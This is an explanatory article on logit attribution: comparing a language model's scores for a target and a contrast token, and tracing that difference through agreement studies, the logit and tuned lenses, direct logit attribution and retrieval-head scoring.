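# Logit attribution: finding the token choice that decides a language model's answer

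## How a model chooses between candidate tokens

Logit attribution is a method for explaining why a language model produced one token rather than another at a given point in its output. A researcher compares the scores the model gave a few candidates, such as two names, two digits or the option letters A and B, and traces the difference to parts of the model, words in the prompt or text the model wrote earlier. The method requires the model's scores and usually its internal values, so most work uses small models or models with publicly released weights.

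Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol that the model treats as one unit. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The vocabularies in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) range from 32,000 to 152,000 tokens. The model uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

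### From the prompt to a score for every token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual description of how they work comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the prompt. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. The layers then run in order, and each one reads the stream and adds its own output to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, although a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

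Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, reads from the residual stream at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. The MLP processes each position separately. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so 1,600 heads and 40 MLPs contribute to every token it writes.

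After the last layer the model takes the residual stream at the final position, rescales it and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one number per token, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(v))

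Here z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so each token becomes part of the input for choosing the next.

### The difference between two logits

Suppose a model is given the prompt "x = 3. x = 7. The value of x is", and the only candidates for the next token are 7, 3 and 5. The prompt and the logits below are invented.

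| Candidate | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.01 |

Under greedy decoding the model always answers 7. Under sampling it answers 3 about 18 times in 100.

To explain the answer, one picks a target token (here 7) and a contrast token, the rival that the model might have written instead (here 3). The logit difference is the target token's logit minus the contrast token's logit, 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. Its meaning follows from the softmax formula. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so the denominator drops out of their ratio:

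p(7) / p(3) = exp(6.0) / exp(4.5) = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(p(7)/p(3)) = z(7) − z(3). The logit difference is therefore the log of the odds between the two tokens, which are about 4.5 to 1 here. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) interprets the logit difference this way when the candidates are two names.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the differences between logits. Logits of 106.0, 104.5 and 102.0 would give the same probabilities as before, because the extra 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. A logit of 6.0 is therefore uninformative on its own. The difference between two logits also doesn't depend on the other candidates. Removing the token 5 from the list would raise the probability of 7 from 0.81 to 0.82 but leave the logit difference at 1.5.

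*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments that replace a model's internal values, gives two relevant reasons to track the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. First, some part of the model may raise the logits of all digits because the sentence needs a number. In a real vocabulary, which includes words as well as digits, that part raises the probability of 7 but does nothing to choose 7 over 3, and its effect cancels in the logit difference. Second, the parts of a transformer add to the residual stream, and so act on logits by addition, but the same addition changes a probability by very different amounts depending on where it started. In the invented example, raising the logit of 7 by 1 lifts its probability from 0.81 to 0.92, and raising it by 1 again lifts it only to 0.97, while the logit difference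 grows by 1 each time. The distortion becomes severe near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, notes that for a token to go from 99% to 99.9999%, its logit has to rise by 9.22, while the log of its probability rises by only 0.01.

Heimersheim and Nanda also point out a weakness of the logit difference. It can grow because the target token's logit rises or because the contrast token's logit falls. Suppose an experimenter damages the model and the logit of 3 falls from 4.5 to 3.0. The difference doubles to 3.0, even though the logit of 7 has not changed. They recommend also looking at the two logits separately.

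### One candidate against all its rivals

A single contrast token is a poor fit where many rivals are live. The alternative is to set the target against all of them together, using the margin

logit(target) − logsumexp(rivals)

where logsumexp means: exponentiate the rivals' logits, add them up and take the logarithm. In the example the rivals 3 and 5 sum to 97.4, whose logarithm is 4.58, so the margin is 6.0 − 4.58 = 1.42. This too is a log-odds. It is the log of the probability of 7 divided by the probability of anything else on the list, log(0.81/0.19), and it comes out slightly below 1.5 because 5 now counts against 7. When the target has one overwhelming rival, the margin and the logit difference nearly coincide.

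*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) measured this kind of margin on the task of assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, with 5,651 codes in the prompt. The median margin in Qwen3-14B at the first letter of a code was 6.02, or odds of about 400 to 1, so most of those choices were not close.

When the top two logits are very close, details unrelated to the question, such as how numbers are rounded, can decide which token the model chooses. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama-1.1B with greedy decoding on 100 school mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. The outputs diverged on 59 of the problems. At the step where they measured the divergence, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly tied. On matched problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. One changed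 token usually changed the rest of the text, and in Qwen2.5-3B the change of format switched 19% of final answers between right and wrong. The number of prompts that a server processes together can also change the chosen token. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) trained models to keep the top two logits further apart, and where tokens still flipped, the median gap was 0.125. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that near-ties are common in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. An attribution of such a small gap would explain a choice that the same model might reverse on other hardware.

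### Several spellings of one answer

A candidate can correspond to more than one token, unlike in the examples so far, because many vocabularies hold the same word twice, once with a leading space and once without. In Llama 3.1, for example, the option letter D is token 35 without the space and token 423 with it. *Say Anything but This* (2026) documents models swapping one form for the other, which changes the token but not the visible word. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that switching between the bare and spaced letters when reading the answer shifted accuracy by up to 11% and changed which model came first on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark.

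To measure whether a model prefers 2 to 3, regardless of how each digit is spelled, we can pool the variants. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, did this for Gemma-2-9B-it choosing between those two digits. They took every single-token form of each digit (bare, after a space, after a line break), combined the logits of each set with logsumexp, and subtracted one pooled logit from the other. This is equivalent to adding the probabilities of the variants, so the result is still a log-odds, but between two answers instead of two tokens. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) pools "True", "true", "TRUE" and their spaced forms in the same way.

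Other papers keep only the best-scoring variant. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) takes the larger of the two probabilities that Qwen3-8B gives a word with and without its space. *RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for yes and no in models that answer questions about images. Taking the maximum can pick a different answer from summing. If an answer has two spellings with logits of 5.0 each and its rival has one spelling at 5.5, the maximum favours the rival, while logsumexp favours the first answer, with a score of 5.69. Summing seems better for finding what the model would answer, since sampling could produce either spelling.

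Whether to count spelling variants can matter more than how to count them. Zeng and colleagues show a question on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a yes-minus-no difference of −0.234 when only the lowercase tokens count and +0.156 when other spellings do, so an attribution would explain a "no" in the first case and a "yes" in the second. Rewording the choice as option letters is riskier still. With SmolVLM-256M, a very small model, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 51.6% when the prompt asked for A or B instead of yes or no. In another run, swapping the two options changed 401 of 500 answers, so the letter choices reflected something other than the model's judgment of the image.

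### Answers of several tokens

The standard score for a candidate with several tokens is the sum of their log-probabilities, each given the prompt and the candidate's earlier tokens. Raw logits are unsuitable for this sum because each step has its own arbitrary baseline, and adding a positive constant at every step would favor candidates with more tokens.

The difference between two such sums is also a log-odds, but between complete strings. If the strings begin with the same tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both sums and cancel. For example, Qwen3-14B writes the diagnosis code N18.9 as the tokens N, 1, 8, a full stop and 9. N18.1 shares the first four tokens, so the difference between the two sums is the logit difference between 9 and 1 at the last step.

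When candidates differ in length, the raw score can favour short answers because every added token lowers the summed log-probability, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues note in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026). They compare two corrections, dividing the score by the number of characters and subtracting the log-probability that the answer would have without the question. Both may rank answers better, but the corrected scores are no longer log-probabilities of the answers, so the difference between two scores is no longer the model's log-odds.

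A short answer can also be the beginning of a longer one. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example of "mat" and "matron" in GPT-2, where the second word starts with the token for the first. "Mat" then always scores at least as high as "matron", even in a sentence about a woman's job. The same problem occurs with numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model about to write 20 gives the token 2 a probability of 0.90 and then gives 0 a probability of 0.95. The candidate "2" scores 0.90 and "20" scores 0.86, so the wrong answer scores higher. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, add a line break to the end of every candidate and include its probability in the score. If the model gives a line break after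 2 a probability of 0.04, the score for "2" drops to 0.036.

Researchers often rescale the candidates' probabilities to sum to one. Ding (2026), in *JET*, gives the example of two answers with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, which become 0.75 and 0.25. Rescaling keeps the odds at 3 to 1 but hides the fact that the model would most likely have written neither answer.

### Position, push and rule

With a target, a contrast and a score in hand, there are three separate things to find out about an answer.

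One question is where in the text the model decided its answer. In the invented prompt, the next token is the answer, so the decision is made there. Had the model begun "The value of x is clearly", the choice between 7 and 3 would have come later, and in a long worked solution the deciding token may be far into the text. Saha Roy also distinguishes the point at which a forced early answer would already be correct from the point at which the model decides.

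Another question is what influenced the choice at that position. The logit difference of 1.5 depends on the final residual stream, which is a sum, so we can divide the difference among the heads and MLPs that contributed to it. We can also ask which words of the prompt those parts were drawing on, perhaps the digit 7 or the second "x =".

The last question is which rule the pushes together implement, where a rule is a procedure that predicts the model's pick across inputs. "Take the latest value of x", "take the largest number" and "take the last number in the prompt" all predict 7, and a head that copies 7 to the final position is compatible with all three. Swapping the two assignments, to "x = 7. x = 3.", separates the largest-number rule, which still predicts 7, from the other two, which now predict 3. Inserting "y = 5." before the question in the original prompt separates the last-number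 rule, which now predicts 5, from the latest-value rule, which still predicts 7.

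## Comparing verb forms to infer a grammar rule, 2016 to 2020

Before most language models were transformers, researchers were already comparing candidate outputs to infer which rule a model follows, starting with English grammar. A present-tense verb agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, so "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are". A model that follows this rule ranks "are" above "is", while a model that makes the verb agree with the latest noun ranks "is" higher. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the main noun and the verb and differs from the main noun in number, is a misleading noun, which linguists call an agreement attractor. After "The keys to the cabinets", both rules predict "are", so the model's answer can't be used to tell which rule it follows.

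### Predicting singular or plural

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, built a large test of this kind from Wikipedia. They collected about 1.35 million sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off before the verb, and recorded whether the verb was singular or plural. They trained on only 9% of these sentences and kept 90% for testing, so that the test would include enough of the rarer constructions.

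Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models at the time. An LSTM processes one word at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden units, from each word to the next. This one had 50 hidden units, and its only task was to output "singular" or "plural".

The model erred in 0.83% of cases. A version that saw only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, erred in 4.2%. A list of nouns was enough to solve most of the problems, so the low error rate does not show that the model had mastered the subject rule.

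The informative cases are those where the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, because the latest-noun rule gets all of them wrong. The LSTM got 6.5% wrong when the subject was singular and 5.4% when it was plural. With four such misleading nouns in a row, its error rate was 17.6%, while the nouns-only networks reached up to 84%. The LSTM was therefore not simply following the latest noun, but it was not reliably following the subject either, since its errors rose with each added misleading noun. It also relied on small grammatical words. When a relative clause contained one misleading noun, the LSTM erred in 9.9% of cases if a word like "that" opened the clause and in 25% if nothing did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

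### Two verb forms as target and contrast

That network had only two possible outputs and did not predict words, so Linzen and colleagues trained a separate LSTM as a language model. It learned to predict the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000, without labels for singular and plural. To test it, they compared the probabilities it gave to the verb that occurred in each sentence, such as "write", and to its other form, "writes", after the same opening words. They counted the model as correct if the form from the sentence had the higher probability.

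For "The keys to the cabinet", the test is whether P(are) > P(is). This is true exactly when the logit difference is positive, with "are" as the target token and "is" as the contrast token.

The language model erred in 6.78% of all cases, eight times as often as the number-prediction network. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (Linzen, 2018) reports that its error rate rose above 50% on the hardest cases, which had four misleading nouns. A model that had only lost track of the subject would be wrong about half the time, so the higher rate suggests that the misleading nouns were pushing the model toward the wrong form. A much larger language model from Google, with 1.04 billion parameters, did little better. It erred in 28.5% of cases with one misleading noun, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences.

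Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone doesn't teach a network agreement. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) overturned this conclusion. Gulordava and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units per layer, tuned its training settings carefully, and tested it on the same Wikipedia problems. It did nearly as well as the network trained directly on number. The 2016 failure was therefore due to the particular language models tested. Gulordava and colleagues did not determine which differences between those models and theirs mattered.

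### Matched sentences

A model can also choose the right verb without using grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could pick "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the model had to give "finds" a higher probability than "find".

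In English, the model's accuracy fell from 81.0% on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonsense ones. Always choosing the more frequent verb form scored 42.5% on the nonsense sentences. The English test had only 41 original sentences, so these figures are rough. In Italian, the model scored 85.5% on nonsense sentences and human volunteers scored 88.4%. The larger the model's difference in log-probability between the two forms, the more often the volunteers chose the correct one.

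In the nonsense sentences, neither verb form was ever the model's most likely next word, so the comparison shows only which of the two had the higher probability.

In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) used templates to generate about 350,000 minimal pairs, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that were otherwise as similar as possible. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which let them test errors that no single next word reveals, such as "Most students have ever lived here" against the correct "No students have ever lived here". The drawback is that every word affects the total probability. Their LSTM scored only 40% on pairs like this one. It seemed to detect the error at "ever", but still gave the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability overall, probably because of common word combinations unrelated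 to grammar.

Their results for sentences such as "The authors that the minister likes laugh" show why candidate rules need testing on sentences where they predict different verb forms. The table compares the LSTM's accuracy on the final verb with that of three simple rules.

| Subject | Latest noun | Subject rule | Latest-noun rule | Always singular | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| author | minister | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
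| author | ministers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 51% |
| authors | minister | 100% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| authors | ministers | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Guessing doesn't explain the LSTM's average of about 50%, because it would give about 50% in every row. No single rule fits the results either. An even mixture of the latest-noun rule and "always singular" would give 100%, 50%, 0% and 50%, which is fairly close. Marvin and Linzen likewise describe both an influence from the irrelevant noun and a default preference for singular verbs.

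Another candidate rule is that the verb agrees with the first noun of the sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet", "keys" is both the subject and the first noun, so this rule and the subject rule give the same verb form. "The bankers knew the officer smiles" distinguishes the two rules, because the subject of "smiles" is the second noun. The LSTM scored 99% on sentences of this type, so it wasn't following the first noun on those sentences.

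In ordinary text, the candidate rules usually predict the same verb form. Linzen notes that 95% of the agreement cases in Wikipedia contain no misleading noun, and that similar networks can generalise differently when two rules always give the same answer in their training data. A high score on a random sample of sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model follows any particular rule.

Accuracy also depends on the verb. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was always right on "is" and "are" in the simplest sentences but only 60% right on "swims". In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argue that such tests overestimate how consistently models conjugate arbitrary verbs, and found that models score up to 40% better on verbs to which they assign high probability in the sentence. Accuracy varies by language too. Basque verbs agree with up to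 three parts of the sentence, and in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) found that an LSTM was much less accurate in Basque than in English, even on ordinary sentences. They also found tentative signs that it relied on nearby words.

### Looking inside the network

These experiments compare outputs, but different internal processes can produce the same preference. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of the preference in the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. They set each of its 1,300 hidden units to zero in turn (a procedure called ablation) and repeated the agreement test.

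One unit carried a plural subject's grammatical number across the words between the subject and the verb. Removing it cut accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" from 92.0% to 48.0%. A second unit did the same for singular subjects, and removing it cut accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" from 87.2% to 54.2%. Other units tracked the number of the latest noun, updating at each new one.

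So a single network contained parts that followed the subject and parts that followed the latest noun. The two subject-tracking units almost always stored the subject's number correctly, even when the network chose the wrong verb. The wrong verb alone would not have revealed this. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the latest-noun units sometimes overrode the subject-tracking units, but did not test this.

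In an earlier experiment on the same LSTM, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (*Under the Hood*, 2018) changed the network's internal state instead of removing parts of it. They trained a small classifier to predict the verb's number (singular or plural) from that state. Just after the network read the subject, they nudged the state so that the classifier's prediction moved towards the correct number. Accuracy on the original English sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. The nudge relied on knowing the right answer, so the method can't be used to improve a model in practice, but the result shows that the state at the subject affects the network's choice of verb form several words later.

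One of their examples begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". The score of "suggests" minus that of "suggest" rose from −0.06 to 0.75, which reversed the model's choice. Nearly all of the change came from a lower score for "suggest", the wrong form.

### Ratios of two candidate words

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) compared two candidate words while intervening inside transformers. They studied gender bias, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-2 models, and measured the ratio p(he)/p(she), which is the exponential of the logit difference between the two words.

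In their worked example, the model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect of the change as

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

In terms of the logit difference, the same edit moves the model from −1.97 to 2.57, a shift of 4.54.

They then split the effect by asking how much of it passes through a given part of the model, such as one attention head:

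- For the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but give that part the value it would have had with "man".
- For the direct effect, they change the prompt to "man" but hold that part at its "nurse" value.

The first of these is an early form of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one of the model's internal values with its value from a run on another prompt. If this changes the ratio a lot, the replaced part carries information that matters to the choice.

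To test attention heads, they used longer prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", compared the candidate continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. Many of the other 134 also mattered, because they reduced the effect, and leaving them out helps a small group match the total.

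Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to verbs again. They swapped singular and plural subjects and measured how the ratio between the two verb forms' probabilities changed. Misleading phrases between subject and verb weakened the effect, but adverbs strengthened it, so distance alone did not explain the weakening. Larger GPT-2 models did not always have stronger preferences, even though larger models choose the correct form more often.

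Finlayson and colleagues also measured the indirect effect of individual neurons. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects grew towards the last layers of GPT-2. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the end. From this difference, they infer that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one for adjacent words and one for separated words, but where the effects occur doesn't show what each mechanism computes. The outputs alone would have given no reason to suspect two mechanisms, because the rule that a verb agrees with its subject predicts the right verb in both kinds of sentence.

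### Agreement in current models

Recent models handle much harder sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a large model outperformed people on almost all the tested structures that nest one subject-verb pair inside another. Misleading nouns still affect the strength of the preference, at least in models of modest size. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-3. Surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, averaged 5.5 bits for correct verbs and 11.3 bits for incorrect ones. The 5.8-bit gap corresponds to a logit difference of about 4.0, or odds of about 56 to 1.

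After a singular subject, as in "The slogan on the poster", the gap between "was" and "were" was about 7.2 bits, or odds of roughly 150 to 1 in favor of "was". Changing "poster" to "posters" reduced the gap to about 4.9 bits, or roughly 30 to 1. The correct verb was still more probable on average, so a test that only counted right answers would largely miss the change. In sentences with relative clauses, the models differed markedly, and none reproduced the pattern found in human readers.

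Researchers have not settled whether such models use one general rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) finds that performance varies among difficult sentences in ways that may point to more specific patterns or surface shortcuts. Interventions do show that information at the subject noun helps determine the verb. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Solinsky and Pakhomov removed internal features associated with "plural" from plural subjects in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The model then produced singular verbs. Features associated with "singular" had less influence, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

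## Splitting a logit difference among a model's parts, 2020 to 2022

Vig, Finlayson and their colleagues found the influential parts of GPT-2 by changing internal values and running the model again. A single ordinary run is also informative, because the model computes its final logits from a sum that every part adds to. Researchers first used that sum to follow a prediction from layer to layer, and then to divide a logit difference among individual heads, MLPs and neurons.

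### Reading a prediction between layers

The residual stream is a vector of the same length after every layer, so a researcher can multiply it by the unembedding after an early layer and get a logit for every token. These are the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. Subtracting one candidate's logit from the other's at each layer shows how the model's preference builds up and at which layer the target token overtakes the contrast token.

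The logit lens works poorly on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that with BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had last read. The lens was also biased, giving some tokens more probability on average than the model does. To measure the bias, they averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, at an intermediate layer and at the output, and compared the averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, on a measure that is zero when two distributions match. The gap between the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, a model 75 times larger, was only 0.0068 bits.

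Such a bias can mislead anyone who compares two candidates. If the lens ranks 3 above 7 at layer 10 regardless of the prompt, a switch to 7 at layer 20 may only mean that the bias has disappeared.

Belrose and colleagues give two causes for the logit lens's errors. The average output of later layers is not zero, and the lens leaves it out. The directions in which a model stores information also shift with depth, so the unembedding, which fits the last layer, decodes earlier ones incorrectly. Their tuned lens corrects for both. For each layer they trained a matrix A and a vector b, and applied the logit lens to Ah + b instead of to the residual stream h. The vector stands in for the average output of the skipped layers, and the matrix converts the layer's directions into those of the last layer. They trained the lens to match the model's own final probabilities rather than to predict the correct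 next token, so training does not reward it for learning things the model has not learned. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and it predicted text better on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

A trained lens may pick up information at an early layer that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by finding the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removing them from the model's residual stream. These directions also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output.

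A looped model, which runs one block of layers several times for each token, needs no such correction. Every pass ends at the same place in the network, so the model's usual output layers can decode each one. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, used this to find a token's decision iteration, the first pass whose top-ranked token stays the same in all later passes. In six of the eight small looped models they examined, the top token after the first pass was already final for 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answers. In a seventh, LoopUS, 96% were final by the second pass. The top token settled gradually only in Huginn, where 33% were final after the first pass and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes.

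In the six models that decided early, 73% to 88% of the total change in output probabilities came after the decision, and the gap between the top two tokens continued to widen. The size of the final logit difference is therefore a poor guide to when a model decided.

These percentages cover every token of an answer, including the many routine tokens in a worked solution, so they are not evidence that the models solved the problems on the first pass. The top token also switched about equally often on easy and hard mathematics problems, as one would expect if routine tokens dominate the average.

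### Dividing the difference among the parts

The logit lens gives running totals of the logits. Elhage and colleagues looked instead at the separate terms of the sum, because they considered heads and neurons more basic than the residual stream they add to. Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs, but the same arithmetic applies to larger transformers.

Let x be the final residual stream at the position where the model chooses, which is the token's embedding (the starting vector) plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Each token v has a vector u(v), its column of the unembedding. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the logit of v is the dot product x · u(v), which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The difference between target token a and contrast token b is then

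z(a) − z(b) = x · u(a) − x · u(b) = x · d, where d = u(a) − u(b)

Because x is a sum, x · d is a sum too, and each part c contributes c · d.

The complication is the rescaling before the unembedding. In GPT-2 it has four steps: subtract the average of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, multiply each entry by a learned weight, and add a learned constant. Every step except the division is the same for all prompts, so one can build those steps into the unembedding. The division depends on the whole stream and therefore on every part at once. The usual solution is to run the model, record the standard deviation it actually used, and treat that number as fixed. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations for this approach, which is called direct logit attribution. With s for one divided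 by the recorded standard deviation,

contribution of part c = s × (c · d)

The contributions add up exactly to the model's logit difference, apart from any constant added by the normalisation or unembedding. They do not show what would happen if a part were removed, because removing it would also change the scale for all the others.

Here is the calculation for the invented prompt "x = 3. x = 7. The value of x is", with 7 as the target and 3 as the contrast. Suppose that the residual stream has only two entries, that the direction d is (2, −1), and that the scale s is 1/2.

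| Part | Adds to the stream | Dot product with (2, −1) | Contribution | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | (2, −0.4) | 4.4 | +2.2 | 9.0 |
| Second head | (−0.6, 0.6) | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| MLPs | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | +0.4 | 1.5 |
| Embedding | (0, 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Total | (1.9, 0.8) | 3.0 | +1.5 | 4.5 |

The total is the earlier logit difference of 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. The first head alone would give odds of 9 to 1, and the second head shifts the odds towards 3. A further head that added (1, 2) would add nothing to the difference, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, although it might raise the logits of both digits a lot.

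If the parts ran in the order embedding, first head, MLPs, second head, the running totals at this scale would be −0.2, 2.0, 2.4 and 1.5. The logit lens would show a similar rise and fall but different numbers, because it recomputes the scale at each layer.

Direct logit attribution credits a head only with its direct effect on the logits, which Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, distinguishes from its indirect effect. The direct effect comes from the head's output, which stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding unchanged. The indirect effect arises when later layers take that output as input and add something different because of it, and the method credits this effect to those layers. In the example, the first head might contribute +2.2 only because an earlier head, with a direct contribution of zero, supplied the position of the latest value.

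### Splits by neuron and by source token

An MLP's output is itself a sum over its neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector multiplied by its activation, the number it computed for this prompt. The dot product of that scaled vector with d is the neuron's contribution to the logit difference.

A head's output is a weighted sum of what the head reads at each position, so it can be split by source token, the token from which the head copies information. Suppose the first head in the example reads both assignments, and that after weighting, the 7 yields (2.2, −0.6) and the 3 yields (−0.2, 0.2). Their contributions to the logit difference are +2.5 and −0.3, which sum to the head's +2.2. This head therefore favours 7 because it reads the 7.

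In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could calculate the effect of every possible source token on the logits from the weights alone. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads were largely copying, in that reading a token raised the logit of that same token. They also found a flaw in such small models. A head's choice of where to read depends on both the current token and the source token, but what it then adds to the logits depends only on the source token. A head that helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by reading "keep" must therefore also raise the logits for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

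In two-layer models, researchers found pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence. A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raises that token's logit. After "Mary Smith met Mary", an induction head favours "Smith". These heads worked even on repeated strings of random tokens, so they did not rely on common word combinations.

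Researchers have recently used the source-token split to find the heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. Earlier methods detected heads that attend to the answer and copy it. But a question may require the model to read about the Eiffel Tower and answer "Yuki", the person the text connects with it. A head can then attend to "Eiffel Tower" while raising the logit of "Yuki", so its attention weights alone do not show what it contributes.

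Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, introduced LOCOS, which scores each head using its direct contribution to the answer's logit. It calculates this contribution for every source token, sums it over the passage that holds the fact, and subtracts the average for a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. In their illustration, which uses made-up values, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head's score for that step is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. One token in the passage contributes 1.3 although it receives only 8% of the head's attention.

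LOCOS subtracts the part of a head's contribution that doesn't depend on where the head attends. But it has no contrast token, so a head that attends to the passage and raises every name's logit equally would still score well.

To test the scores, Gema and colleagues disabled the top-ranked heads by replacing the vector that steers each head's attention with an average. They then measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B cut the overlap from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which matches attended tokens to the answer, cut it only to 0.292. A version of LOCOS that used attention weights in place of logit contributions cut it to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling the top 20 heads from the attention-only version did more damage than disabling the top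 20 from LOCOS. In all the models tested, disabling the LOCOS heads left simple arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts near their usual level.

The test could be called circular, because removing heads chosen for raising the answer's logit is bound to lower it. Gema and colleagues respond that disabling the heads with the most negative scores did no harm, even though these heads also contribute strongly to the answer from other parts of the text. This only partly answers the objection, because a score can also be negative when a head lowers the answer's logit by attending to the relevant passage, and we wouldn't expect removing such a head to do harm.

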